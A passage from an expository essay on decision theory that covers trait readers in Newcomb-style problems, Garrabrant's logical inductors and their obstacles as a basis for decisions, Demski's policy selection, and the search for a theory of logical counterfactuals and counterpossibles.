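| Detects reasoning 40% of the time | $700,000 / $301,000 | $399,000 |
| Looks for the trait | $700,000 / $301,000 | −$1,000 |

The trait reader plays the same role as the parasite in the toxoplasmosis problem, although she is called a predictor in the story. If a reader detects the agent's reasoning with probability w, and her forecasts otherwise do not depend on it, one-boxing is better when w exceeds 0.1%. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a similar player is better when w exceeds one half.

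A record of correct forecasts is not enough to measure w. An experimenter could compare the reader's accuracy among people who share the trait, or persuade some people to reason differently before the reading and see whether the forecasts change. Even then, someone who first thinks about the problem after the reading has to assume that her face already showed how she would reason. Measuring w is harder for two similar people in separate rooms, because changing one person's reasoning has no physical effect on the other's.

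Meulemans and colleagues handle such links with an "embedded equilibrium". The modeller writes the relation between the players' policies into the model, and each player takes it into account when considering a change of policy. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But everyone has to agree in advance on how the policies are related, so w is still an input.

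### Probabilities for unproved statements

All three cases need a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves them, and Garrabrant and colleagues supply one. Their method treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's current probability. A slow process proves theorems one after another, while computer programs trade shares based on predictions of what it will prove.

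A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that these traders cannot exploit, meaning that no polynomial-time strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for digits too distant to calculate. A trader could sell one share for each n and pay out about 10 cents on average, making 20 cents a share forever. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents.

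Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute such prices. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can verify them. For example, it can learn that two statements cannot both be true and give them probabilities that add up to at most 1, even if it cannot yet prove or refute either. The algorithm does not make decisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

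### Two obstacles to using these probabilities

The natural next step is an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate each act's expected payoff, conditional on taking that act, and takes the act with the highest estimate. Garrabrant described two obstacles to this approach in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017).

One difficulty is that the agent never observes the results of acts it does not take. In the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader can bet that taking the $10 bill would pay almost nothing, with the bet void unless the agent takes the $10. The agent believes the resulting price and takes the $5, just as a proof-based agent would after finding a spurious proof that the $10 is worse. The bet is then void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

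Occasional random exploration fixes the problem in this example, but it creates the same problem that arises when a Newcomb predictor cannot foresee random draws. If the agent also gets a large bonus when the inductor expects it to take the $5, it still learns to take the $10 and loses the bonus, because the inductor cannot foresee when it will explore. Garrabrant notes that the agent learns to defect against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, for the same reason.

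The other obstacle is that a logical inductor has no prior to return to. In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between $5 and $10, and it knows a secret bit that a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1. But on 0 the agent gains nothing by taking the $5, and on 1 it cannot affect what it would have done on 0, so it always takes the $10. Poker players face a similar problem when they must play some hands so as to hide what they hold. An ordinary updateless agent would choose its policy from its prior, before learning the bit.

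### Choosing a policy from an earlier state

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) offers a partial substitute for a prior. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for acting on its later, better-informed probabilities.

If the weaker predictor has enough time to follow how the agent chooses its policy, one-boxing is the best policy, because the predictor will respond to it. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes just under 5% of the time and average almost $1,000,050. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, the agent pays if the early inductor could not work out the digit.

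The method works only if the agent chooses before it knows the forecast or the digit, but if it chooses too early, its probabilities are unreliable and it may make sacrifices for the sake of absurd possibilities. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principle for picking the moment. It also appears to fail on Troll Bridge, where the early state eventually becomes powerful enough to find the argument against crossing.

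### The search for a theory of logical counterfactuals

Policy selection does not require working out what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for working this out, which would have to specify which laws of logic fail in the imagined case and what else changes as a result. In their example, people can reason sensibly about how internet security would collapse if P equalled NP, and this reasoning would still seem sound after a proof that P and NP differ. Ordinary logic cannot distinguish this conclusion from an absurd one.

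The main proposals since then cover only parts of this. Provability-based definitions give no answer for acts that the agent provably avoids, and FDT's graphs require the modeller to know the logical links already. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) tried to build counterfactuals from a logical inductor, but its author later added a note saying the article has major flaws. Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism, which does not use logical counterfactuals, basically solves problems such as Newcomb's and counterfactual mugging, though its simplest encoding fails for transparent boxes.

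Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents "counterpossibles". On David Lewis's theory of conditionals, all of them are true, because no possible world makes the antecedent true. Other theories add impossible worlds to distinguish true counterpossibles from false ones. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) belongs to this literature. A logic of counterpossibles can determine which inferences are valid, but an agent also needs to know which impossible situation is relevant. This question does not arise in the 2026 machine-checked proofs about bounded FairBots, because a FairBot never evaluates what would follow from its own alternative moves.

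Some writers doubt that decision theory needs such a theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. This supposition is coherent, since such agents could exist, but the modeller still has to say what else would be different about an agent of that kind, as the two face readers show.

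Demski goes further, arguing that an agent inside a decision problem cannot put different agents into it and compare the results, as someone outside could, because it is already part of the situation. Going back to an earlier state of knowledge recovers something like the outside view, but each amount of computing power gives a different version, and Demski sees no reason to call any one of them correct. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, as in EDT. To deal with Troll Bridge, he suggests computing the two separately, so that they agree in real situations but can differ in some hypothetical ones. He had not yet constructed an agent that does this.
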